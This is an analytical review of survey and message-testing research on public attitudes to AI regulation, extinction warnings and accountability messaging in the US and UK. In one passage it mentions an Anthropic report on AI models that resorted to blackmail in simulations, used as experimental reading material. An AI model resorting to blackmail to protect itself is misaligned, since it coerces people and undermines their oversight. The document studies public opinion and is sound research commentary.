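*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, the slide deck in which Blue Rose Research published much of this work, combines several online surveys. In one survey of 6,265 people, conducted on December 8–9, 2025, 64% thought America is rigged. The main questions on attitudes to AI come from a separate survey of 8,559 people in January 2026, in which 57% said AI was advancing too fast. In the same survey, 69% thought AI would be mostly harmful if it became more intelligent than humans, and 17% thought it would be mostly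 beneficial.

In March, the firm asked 2,716 people about reassurances from leaders in government and the technology industry. Two-thirds distrusted the claim that AI would not cause widespread job losses, and 56% distrusted the claim that its economic gains would benefit everyone.

Between January 2025 and March 2026, Blue Rose tested how much each of more than 1,000 social media videos increased support for Democrats. According to the last slide, "AI-specific populism" increased support more than other topics did. In the slide's example script, AI is about to eliminate most jobs, and "mega-corporations" plan to fire everyone and keep the profits. The script promises a guaranteed job, healthcare and protection from losing one's home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires.

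Blue Rose's measure tracks changes in votes, which can differ from changes in views on AI. A viewer might switch to the Democrats because of the healthcare promise without changing their mind about AI companies. Another might come away wanting strict rules for those companies but still vote Republican, and the video would count as a failure by Blue Rose's measure. That second viewer matters to anyone who needs votes from both parties to pass a safety law.

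The data-centre research, which Blue Rose carried out for the climate group America Is All In, included a test of messages for candidates for governor. These are some of the effects on support, in percentage points:

| Message | Effect |
|---|---|
| People should make high-stakes decisions, and corporations must not hide behind algorithms | +1.9 |
| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | +1.7 |
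| Make AI companies get artists' permission and pay them | +1.3 |
| Put children's safety first | +1.3 |
| Stand up to Trump and his billionaire donors over data centres | +0.6 |
| Oppose data centres that push costs onto local communities | +0.6 |

The top message is mostly about accountability and ends with the claim that voters deserve "a human being who is accountable". The two messages about Big Tech's money and influence had about a third of its effect, and Blue Rose concluded that abstract ideas such as fairness and corruption work less well.

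That seems to conflict with the success of the populist videos. Perhaps people liked the job and healthcare guarantees in those videos more than the attack on corporations. The differences between the messages for governors could also be noise. Detecting a gap of 1.3 points takes around 23,000 people per message, by the formula for comparing two messages. Blue Rose gives no sample size for this test, but in its *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026), 5,474 people tested 21 messages, which is about 260 per message if each person saw one. Adjusting for what is already known about each voter reduces the number needed, but probably not to a few hundred.

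Even so, Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding tech companies to account. The group argues that campaigns would not have paid for these advertisements without conclusive message tests. But the most common theme linked Big Tech and data centres to living costs or corruption in Washington, much like the messages that did poorly in Blue Rose's test. Either the campaigns had better evidence than Blue Rose's, or their tests were less conclusive than Tech Oversight assumes.

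### The case against Blue Rose's survey

In March 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) attacked the affordability deck as a Democratic messaging document presented as research. Its *Polling as Propaganda* calls the poll "anti-technology, anti-business, populist propaganda". ITIF is hardly neutral either, as a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation and has received funding from technology companies. Blue Rose doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

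The strongest objection is to the example script, which opens by claiming that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. Blue Rose cites no source for this, and ITIF says mainstream economic estimates are nowhere near it. This weakens the evidence as well as raising a question of honesty, because if a false number helped persuade viewers, the result is a poor guide to how a truthful advertisement would perform. However, this was one script among more than 1,000 videos, and ITIF writes as if it were the whole test.

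ITIF also objects to a question in which people had to choose between helping workers, even if that limits tech companies' profits, and helping the companies innovate, even if they eliminate American jobs. Respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%. ITIF points out that this framing makes one side's gain the other's loss. Someone who wants both innovation and help for workers has no good answer, so the result is weak evidence of which policies people want.

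Blue Rose's claim that voters see living costs and AI as "one unified threat" is also weakly supported. The "rigged" question and the main questions about AI attitudes went to different samples, so these results can't show that the same people hold both views, let alone connect them.

ITIF's charge that Blue Rose chose its headlines selectively mostly fails. ITIF says Blue Rose played down an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) and led with the 69% who feared superhuman AI. Both results are on the same slide, under a headline that says Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF calls the even split the public's actual sentiment, but when another question in the same deck asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

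The criticism applies better to the data-centre research. According to its closing summary, nearly 7 in 10 people think "AI's rise" will be mostly harmful for society, but the question was about AI more intelligent than humans.

ITIF's claim that Blue Rose primed respondents with loaded language is unsupported. The line about a rigged system using technology to "further stack the deck" comes from Blue Rose's commentary. The question itself also offered the view that America is mostly fair and hard work pays off. Question order could still have influenced the answers, but ITIF gives no evidence that it did.

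### Five messages in Britain

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) tested messages that blame companies alongside one about catastrophic risk. Daniel Stone runs the research group Diffusion. The Minderoo Foundation funded the work but, according to Stone, had no role in the design or conclusions. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in November and December 2025, and weighting reduced the sample to 2,774.

Everyone took a dial test of all five messages in random order, then rated how persuasive each one was:

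| Message | What it asks for | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | AI companies must get creators' consent and pay them | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Safeguards that keep AI under human control | 70.4 |
| Innovation and growth | Clear rules for serious threats and less red tape | 67.1 |

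Stone concludes that the best messages name who is responsible, describe a concrete harm and offer a clear remedy. That may be good advice, but five messages are too few to establish it. The copyright message accuses American firms "led by billionaires" of robbery and also defends artists, whom many listeners presumably like, so its high rating could come from either the accusation or the defense. There was also no control group.

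Stone also interprets the dial scores inconsistently. In two groups, scores fell below the neutral point of 50 while the workers message described corporations replacing British workers, and Stone took this as disapproval of the corporations. When the average dipped to 49.7 after the long-term message, Stone took it as a sign of disagreement with the message, although either explanation could fit both dips.

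In a separate forced-choice question that asked directly about billionaires, 63.5% of people preferred reining in their power, while 27.1% preferred supporting businesses and engineers. Diffusion stresses that majorities of both Green supporters (90%) and supporters of the right-wing populist party Reform UK (55%) chose reining in billionaires. Conservatives were almost evenly divided.

Stone tested two wordings of the billionaire option. One said billionaires were using AI to enrich themselves at the expense of jobs and wages, and the other said they were using it to take over people's lives and the country. The report's text says the takeover wording did slightly better among the most populist groups. But its chart shows the opposite for the group most alarmed about AI, with 91% choosing the wealth wording and 85% the takeover wording. The test therefore gives no clear reason to prefer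 either wording.

The survey came closer to measuring persuasion with some policy questions that respondents answered twice, the second time after seeing information about AI companies' favourability. Support for government powers to investigate and halt risky systems led support for voluntary safety by 57 points the first time and 62 points the second. Again there was no control group, so the information may not explain all of the increase.

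### American companies and Chinese rivals

Calling the companies American lowered their net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable) from −24 for "AI technology companies" to −33 for "US AI technology companies". Diffusion calls this an A/B comparison but also describes the two labels as "ranked alongside each other". If the same people saw both, the contrast may have exaggerated the difference. The comparison also doesn't show whether calling them American makes people want stricter rules.

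Stone did randomise a question about foreign rivals. One group of respondents rated how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI capabilities. Another group got the same question with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and a third with "before China does":

| Answer | No rival | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very important | 53% | 63% | 55% |
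| Extremely important | 25% | 34% | 32% |
| Not very important at all | 7% | 5% | 10% |

If the groups were about equal in size, the ten-point effect of mentioning the United States is too large to be due to chance. Diffusion says mentioning China polarised people. The mention probably made some of them more emphatic, but the rise in "not very important at all" answers from 7% to 10% could easily be due to chance.

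Diffusion also warns that naming the wrong rival "backfires", because the China wording lowered the importance rating by 8 points among 2024 Green voters. But these voters made up only about 6% of the sample, or roughly 55 people per group, so an 8-point fall could easily be due to chance.

A more basic problem is that the report is unclear about which question people answered. Elsewhere, it shows the same percentages in a chart about the importance of "strong laws to regulate AI". The question about developing AI is very different, since someone could want Britain to build more AI and regulate it less. The added phrase about relying on American technology makes sense only with the question about developing AI, so people probably answered that one. If so, the experiment shows that fear of dependence on America increases support for British AI, but it doesn't measure support for regulating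 it.

### Accountability compared with safety

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to an accountability message or a safety message and compared their views afterwards. The nearest comparison is in the UK AI Compass, where the regulator message scored 2.3 points higher than the long-term message. But the regulator message was also about safety, as it asked for powers to switch off unsafe systems, and the scores were ratings of the messages rather than measures of people's views after reading them.

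Lundgren and Tallberg compared the two ideas as features of a policy. Their respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety ahead of innovation made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, roughly four times the effect of putting government in charge instead of companies.

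On this evidence, people care more about what the rules are for than about who enforces them. But nobody in the experiment read an argument about company power, and reading one might have made them care more about enforcement. The AI Policy Institute also compared policies rather than arguments, and found that American voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative it offered.

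Arguments for holding AI companies accountable also depend on people trusting whoever would do it. In Britain, 85% want stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80% distrust the government's ability to control AI. Some liberals in the Engagious focus groups similarly expected companies to flout the rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" An independent body may be easier to defend. Regulators in general had a net favourability of +26 in the UK survey, while the government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models but has no legal powers over companies, had −8. More than half of respondents had no opinion of the institute, so its low score probably reflects obscurity more than distrust.

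## Whether extinction warnings backfire

People who distrust AI companies have a reason to distrust extinction warnings too, since some of the best-known warnings come from the people who run those companies. Some critics and campaigners go further and argue that extinction warnings backfire, meaning that they move people in the opposite direction from the one intended. They can mean at least four different things by this:

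| Kind of backfire | What the reader thinks | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower belief | "This is so far-fetched that I'm less worried than before" | People who read the warning rate the risk lower than a control group does |
| Resistance to the messenger | "They're trying to manipulate me" | The warning makes people angrier, or less trusting of the sender, than a milder message or none |
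| Resignation | "It's true, and nobody can stop it" | People rate the risk higher but become less hopeful about solutions or less willing to act |
| Hype | "If it could kill us all, it must be an amazing product" | People rate AI as more powerful and become keener to use it, invest in it or trust its makers |

Researchers have tested the first kind several times and have some evidence on resignation. They have hardly tested the other two.

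### Belief in the risk

The most useful experiment is by Roniger, who ran it on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford, probably in the summer of 2023. Three groups each read a different article, and a control group read none. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

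The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Roniger's summary mostly ranks the articles without giving averages, but it reports some results for the ends of the seven-point scale. In the control group, 2% gave the risk of an AI existential catastrophe the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating. If the groups were equal in size, the true rise in top ratings was probably between 3 and 11 percentage points.

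If a large group of readers had found the fearful article ridiculous, the lowest rating should have become more common. A smaller group could have reacted that way without causing a detectable increase.

In Hou and colleagues' experiment on human-like language, the "Doomsday" group read much stronger material. The researchers added this group to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views. Its 97 members read seven or eight pages from three sources: a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. They had to pass a reading test, so the results cover only people who had read the material.

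The table compares their change in views with that of the 337 people who read neutral articles about language models, the technology behind chatbots. All the questions used five-point scales:

| Question | "Doomsday" articles | Neutral articles |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | −0.40 | +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | −0.32 | +0.22 |
| Worry about losing control of AI | −0.14 | −0.35 |

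The first two rows show people becoming more negative about AI and less confident in safety testing. The warnings probably also raised worry about losing control, by around 0.2 points compared with the neutral articles. The third row shows this worry falling after people read about catastrophe because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. Beforehand, people judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they judged more extreme ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, but it fell less among those who had read the "Doomsday" articles.

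### A book talk at Harvard

A live audience has more chance to argue back. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience.

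In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 89 of about 180 attendees answered matching surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and 70% is the midpoint of the next range up. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

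People who were newer to the subject were more likely to raise their estimates. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that two people are too few to show that the talk backfired among experts.

The event provides little evidence about the general public. The attendees chose to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and their starting estimate was ten times the 5% median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The Harvard version of the question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. There was no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring.

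Forty people took the first survey but not the second, and their absence could hide a backfire. Most of them probably just didn't bother, but people who disliked the talk may have been the most likely to leave early. If all 40 had become less convinced, decreases would have outnumbered increases 46 to 29.

### The first tests, from 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of extinction risk, ran some of the earliest tests of this kind. In April 2023, it showed each of 350 Americans one of seven news items about AI and extinction, with 50 people per item, and asked them the same questions before and after.

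Average concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise followed an essay in *Time* by Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. If alarming warnings generally lowered belief, his essay would likely have done so.

The researchers also asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction. After reading an article from *The Economist*, 52% of people gave AI more prominence in their answers than before, compared with around 30% for two items from Fox News. More than 80% of the people who read the *Economist* article had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets are more effective, but the items also differed in content, length and who appeared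 in them. Showing everyone the same article under different outlets' names would have isolated the effect of the outlet.

The study had no control group, and some of the increase probably came from the survey itself rather than the news items. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, also lacked a control group.

Judging by these tests and the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, extinction warnings don't seem to lower average belief in the risk, at least in the minutes after people read or hear them.

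### What people say when they reject a warning

In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 people for their view and their reasons. Rethink Priorities sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one answer could fit several:

| Objection | Share of those who disagreed |
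|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% |
| It's science fiction | 3% |

Many people objected to the sentence's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others thought climate change was more urgent. People under 30, the median age, were more likely than older people to say other problems mattered more (43% against 28%).

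Some objectors judged the danger by the technology they used themselves. "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages," one complained. Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that everyone was still here 39 years later. A third didn't see why people couldn't just shut off a dangerous computer. Few people dismissed the risk as science fiction, which fits the Engagious dial tests.

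None of this shows that the warning backfired. These people may have held the same views before they read the sentence, and many who ranked AI below nuclear war may still have thought it dangerous. Rethink Priorities says that comparisons with other threats might provoke a backlash, but notes that its data can't confirm this. An experiment could test it by randomly showing half of respondents the full sentence and the other half a version without the words about pandemics and nuclear war, then asking everyone how worried they are about AI.

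Rethink Priorities warns that people may come up with a reason after deciding they disagree, in which case answering their stated objection would not change their minds.

### Distrust of the messenger

Few, if any, of these objections were about who was giving the warning, which is unsurprising because the sentence names no author. Three years later, when AI executives were giving many of the warnings, Politico's poll asked about their motives. Landymore reports that 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt.

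That is a sizeable minority, but the poll doesn't show whether the warnings made these people suspicious or whether they already distrusted the industry. Suspicion also doesn't necessarily stop people from believing a warning. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), respondents read Elon Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. Many took the warning seriously, but most didn't trust Musk to manage the risk. This combination could be useful to a campaign that wants the government to regulate AI.

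Roniger found a hint of resistance in a randomised experiment. Readers thought the fearful article was less credible than the others, which seems to have offset part of its effect on perceived risk. But readers can find an article less credible without feeling manipulated by it, and the fearful article still raised perceived risk the most.

Reactance is psychologists' term for the resistance people feel when a message seems to pressure or manipulate them. They measure it by asking whether the message made people angry or threatened their freedom to choose. The climate experiment *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* shows how researchers could directly test whether extinction warnings cause reactance. The experiment varied how threatening an appeal was and whether it called for individual action or government policy. More threatening appeals made people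 more afraid, and appeals for individual action produced more reactance than appeals for policy.

If the same is true of AI, a campaign for safety laws may meet less resistance than one that tells people to give up their chatbots. But nobody seems to have tested whether extinction warnings about AI cause reactance. The closest study, *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions* (Oh, Nah and Yang), surveyed 297 people about reactance to the autonomy of the AI products they used, rather than to warnings about AI.

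A direct test would give people the same warning but randomly attribute it to an AI executive, an independent scientist, a campaign group or nobody. Researchers would then ask how manipulated people felt, how much they trusted the sender and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. If resistance to the messenger is a serious problem, the executive's version should do worse than the anonymous one, especially among people who already disliked AI companies.

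### Fear, hope and resignation

Researchers who study health warnings have long argued that fear works best when people also believe they can do something effective about the danger. Otherwise, frightened people may deal with their fear by ignoring the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues expect a similar reaction to extinction warnings, because people avoid thinking about their own deaths.

Roniger asked about two policies that might reduce the danger: a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and a six-month pause on some AI development.

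All three articles raised support for the agency compared with the control group. Average support was highest for the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so the hopeful article may have had a small advantage or none. If the advantage is real, Roniger's analysis suggests that it came from readers finding the article more credible and expecting regulation to be more effective, rather than from feeling hopeful.

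The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for the pause. People who felt more afraid after reading supported it more, and people who felt more hopeful supported it less. This makes sense because someone who has just read that researchers are making good progress on safety has less reason to want them to stop.

The best tone for a campaign might therefore depend on what it is asking for. But Roniger wrote only one article of each kind, so differences in content or quality could explain the results, as Roniger accepted when a reader raised the point. The evidence about feelings is weaker still, because Roniger randomized which article people read but not how afraid they felt. People who were already worried about AI may have been more frightened by the article and also more likely to support a pause anyway.

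On average, people who read either the fearful or the hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for information about AI risk and start conversations about it in the next six months. If the fearful article had left readers resigned, they should have seen little point in doing either. Both articles' effects were fairly small, and people don't always do what they say they will.

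Some people do sound resigned. When Slingshot Strategies asked how people felt about AI replacing jobs, the main reaction was fear, and a smaller share said the process was already too far along to stop. But the question was about job losses, not extinction, and the poll had no control group. To test whether extinction warnings cause resignation, a researcher could show a warning to one group but not another, then ask both how likely a catastrophe is and whether governments could still prevent one. If the warning raised perceived risk but lowered confidence in governments, it would have caused some resignation, even if average support for regulation also rose.

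### Do warnings help to sell AI?

The hype objection became prominent again in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone, adding that this was "not a marketing stunt". In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, answers that even a sincere warning can work as advertising. Serazio argues that companies worth so much must appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history.

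In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls this "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology look powerful. Jones also claims that the warnings are making the public increasingly suspicious, but cites no survey. The warnings are unlikely to have both effects on the same person, because someone who dismisses a warning as nonsense has no reason to be impressed by the technology. Both claims could be true if the warnings impress investors but make the public suspicious.

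Dario Amodei repeated a warning about a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic announced a model so powerful that only selected partners could use it. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Altman runs a competing company and has given bleak warnings of his own. The dispute was about jobs and a restricted product rather than extinction.

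To show that extinction warnings backfire by helping AI companies, a study would have to find that they make people keener to use AI or more willing to trust its makers with it. Finding that a warning makes people think AI is more powerful isn't enough, because anyone persuaded that AI could escape human control has to believe that it is, or will become, very capable. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, for example, made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, which is what the warning was meant to do.

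After reading, Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" group seemed, if anything, to think AI was more powerful and to want less of it. Among those who gave a definite answer, the share who expected AI to replace human experts rose by 9 points. But the share who would rather have AI than a human doctor manage their medical treatment fell by 6 points, and the share who would want AI to do most of the teaching of children fell by 4. None of these changes is clear evidence of an effect, because the group was small and the researchers checked 13 outcomes.

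The readers also described a chatbot in slightly more human terms afterwards, which could be a subtler form of hype. The evidence for this is inconclusive by Hou and colleagues' own standard, although they call it strong. Their Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, was 2.67, below their cutoff of 3.

Polling also gives little sign that alarm has made the public like AI more. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, while trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell. Many things besides extinction warnings could have caused this, and people might use a product more even as they come to dislike it. AI companies could also have used fear in their advertisements if they thought it sold chatbots, but they seem to take a different approach. Serazio studied more than seventy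 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs.

Extinction warnings may affect investors differently. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that making AI sound dangerous helps a few companies raise money, by suggesting that only they can build it safely, but frightens consumers. This version of the hype objection is more plausible, but it is also untested, and surveys of the general public can't test it. Testing it would require recruiting investors, randomly showing them an extinction warning from a company's chief executive, an ordinary description of the company's technology, or nothing, and asking how much they would pay for a stake.

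## Racing arguments and support under opposing arguments

Most experiments on extinction warnings did not include opposing arguments. People read that AI could kill everyone, then answered questions about it minutes later. In politics, they would also hear companies and politicians say that the danger is imaginary, or that China will win if America slows down. One-sided experiments therefore probably overstate the support a campaign will have when a law comes to a vote. When AI Impacts attached counterarguments to its texts, for example, 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk and 7 raised it.

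### Testing a message against its reply

A two-sided test randomly divides people into four groups, which hear the message alone, the reply alone, both or neither. Comparing the first group with the last gives the usual treatment effect. Finding out whether the message still works when somebody answers it takes a different subtraction:

effect under opposition = average answer with both − average answer with the reply alone

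Comparing "both" with "neither" instead would mix the message's effect with the reply's. If the reply lowers support by as much as the message raises it, the comparison will show no change, even though the message may be as effective as it would be without a reply.

Battiston and colleagues' job-loss experiment happens to have this design, because its balanced speech combined the pessimistic and optimistic ones:

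| What people read | Said politicians should intervene |
|---|---|
| No speech | 64% |
| Pessimistic speech | 71% |
| Optimistic speech | 61% |
| Balanced speech | 68% |

The pessimistic case raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points on its own and by 6.6 points among people who also read the optimistic case. Adding the optimistic case seems not to have weakened the effect, although chance could have hidden a drop of about 3 points. But the opposition was mild, because a single politician acknowledged both sides. A rival who attacked the first speaker's claims might reduce the effect more.

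Few message tests are large enough to measure how much an opposing argument reduces a message's effect. Detecting a 5-point reduction would take about 11,000 people, roughly the number in Battiston and colleagues' study. Engagious also used an opposition script, but in focus groups without random assignment.

Political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman have done much of the research on competing arguments. In 2007, they published experiments on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They found that an argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it, and that competition changed the effects of arguments but did not eliminate them. In 2010, they reported that opposing messages tended to cancel out when people received them together. If the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect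 of the earlier one had faded.

If AI is like these issues, a campaign with a strong argument should keep its support when opponents respond with weak ones. But a response that is only as persuasive as the campaign's argument when people hear both together could still outweigh it if it came just before a vote, after the effect of the campaign's message had faded. The effects of the job-loss speeches disappeared within about two months.

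### How convincing people find the replies

Opponents of AI safety rules mostly give four replies: China will win, innovation and medical progress will suffer, government will do the job badly, and the fears are fiction. In summer 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation put several such replies to 1,202 American adults from opt-in panels. They considered a rule that AI programs must pass a test before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. Everyone read five arguments for the rule and five against, and rated each one. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives these ratings for the replies:

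| Reply | Very or somewhat convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and add their own bias | 69% | 25% |
| The private sector can deal with risks faster than government | 64% | 22% |
| Existing laws already make companies liable | 62% | 20% |
| So much caution will hurt innovation | 60% | 20% |
| Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59% | 19% |

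All five arguments against the rule convinced a majority, and the one about bureaucrats was the most convincing to both Democrats and Republicans. The arguments for the rule convinced more people, between 77% and 84%. At the end, 79% favoured the rule and 20% opposed it.

At least 48% of respondents must therefore have found the argument about bureaucrats convincing and still backed the rule. They may have thought it was a fair point that didn't outweigh the others. A company that chose its reply from these ratings could easily pick an argument that people find convincing but that doesn't change their position.

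The survey doesn't show how much the replies reduced support for the rule, because it didn't ask respondents for their views beforehand and had no comparison group that didn't read the replies. Support might have been 90% beforehand, or 70%. The final question also had no "not sure" option, which tends to raise both support and opposition. And the rule was mainly about present harms, so a reply that didn't persuade people here might work better against limits on future systems, where the benefits of caution are harder to see.

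The counterargument that the fears are fiction was barely tested. The background text mentioned that some experts consider worries about uncontrollable AI exaggerated, but no respondents rated that as an argument.

### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026. The institute writes that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached" and that most policy questions set each option against its strongest objection, so the survey looks at first like a better test of support for catastrophe rules under opposing arguments.

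The full wording, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), doesn't bear this out. The table shows the main questions, with any objection that voters read to the more popular position:

| More popular position | Alternative | Objection in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | None | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory standards | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | None | 66% to 21% |
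| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | None | 63% to 17% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | None | 65% to 22% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | America should stay ahead of foreign competitors | 69% to 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | Red tape and slower innovation | 68% to 20% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | Companies understand the technology best | 62% to 24% |
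| Safety tests before release | Oppose | Slower innovation and too much government control | 71% to 13% |
| Formal safety review | Oppose | Red tape, slower innovation and too much official control | 65% to 19% |
| National-security testing | Oppose | Government influence over companies and slower American AI | 59% to 23% |
| Guaranteed off switch | Disagree | None | 86% to 6% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | Disagree | None | 84% to 7% |
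| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | Disagree | None | 82% to 8% |

The three choices between standards, a ban and no regulation include no arguments against any option. In the most lopsided choice, respondents read that standards would prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. They read that under no regulation, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and the companies would face no new rules. The description of no regulation doesn't mention China, cures for diseases or any other reason to prefer it. The 78% is a sound measure of how many people prefer standards to no regulation, but not of how many would still prefer them after an opposing campaign.

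Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative offered. Support for the ban on more powerful AI was 63% against no regulation and 21% against mandatory standards. At least 29% of voters must have picked the ban in the first case and standards in the second. The institute sensibly interprets this as people rejecting the lack of rules more than asking for a prohibition. A campaign group and an industry group could each truthfully cite the result that favours its position.

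Support for banning local data centres followed the same pattern. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose to keep them out of their community. That fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with safety and security rules, though the wording of the ban was the same.

Question format probably explains part of the gap between the results above 80% and the rest. People tend to agree with statements, and these three are easy to accept. The off-switch question, for example, leaves out who would hold the switch and what it would cost. The statement about Congress combines a claim that there is "a serious risk" of losing control with a call for action, so someone who doubted the risk but liked oversight had no good answer. But the policies differ too, so we can't separate their effect from that of the format.

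Objections seem to have affected voters' support less than the alternatives they were offered. Safety tests before release got 71% support with an objection attached, while required review got 65% without one when voters could choose voluntary review instead. The weakest of the eight results the institute groups as support for federal oversight was 59%, which still led by 36 points. The questions that included objections also gave the supporters' case, usually in one sentence, so they are closer to real politics than the rest of the survey.

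The objections are still mild versions of the opposing case. "Red tape" is an abstract drawback, whereas an advertisement would probably show a patient waiting for a treatment. Here too, the objections don't include the claim that the fears are fiction.

The institute says it tested several topics with split samples, in which different people see different wordings. But its published results give a smaller sample size only for two questions, about past voting and party leaning, so everyone may have answered every version. If so, some people may have chosen later answers to match their earlier ones. If the survey followed the published order, respondents had also read repeatedly about cyberattacks and biological weapons before choosing between standards and no regulation.

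Repeating the question elsewhere doesn't solve these problems. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that voters in competitive Senate states chose guardrails over no regulation by 81% to 6%, and voters in toss-up House districts by 81% to 8%. This shows that the preference holds where elections are close, but these voters were given a similar choice to the one before.

Lundgren and Tallberg's policy experiment in seven countries provides better evidence that support is broad. Participants rated even the less popular features of AI rules above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so they weren't just backing one attractive design. But they didn't hear arguments against regulation.

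### Racing with China

The reply about China is unusually influential among American politicians. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes Republicans and Democrats arguing that America must not lose the AI race, so regulation must not hold it back. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Senators from both parties talked about beating China at the same hearing.

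People also cite the race as a reason for everyone to slow down together, so someone who accepts that there is a race still has to decide whether to try to win it or support ending it.

The argument that China would pull ahead should reduce support for some rules more than others. It is a serious objection to a ban that binds only American companies or to standards that America shares only with its allies, but a much weaker one to a treaty that China signs and inspectors can enforce.

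The AI Policy Institute named China in an objection only once, in a question about working with other countries on shared safety standards. Supporters argued that AI risks cross borders and that coordinating with allies would stop companies from moving to places with weaker rules. Opponents warned of foreign influence over American companies and of adversaries like China developing AI without restrictions. Voters backed the idea by 55% to 26%, the lowest support of any safety proposal presented with an objection.

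That might mean the point about China is the strongest opposing argument, but this question can't establish that, because the objection contained several arguments and the policy differed from the others. A better test would add the same sentence about China to the question about the temporary ban, where it should reduce support most, and leave it out for a random half of respondents.

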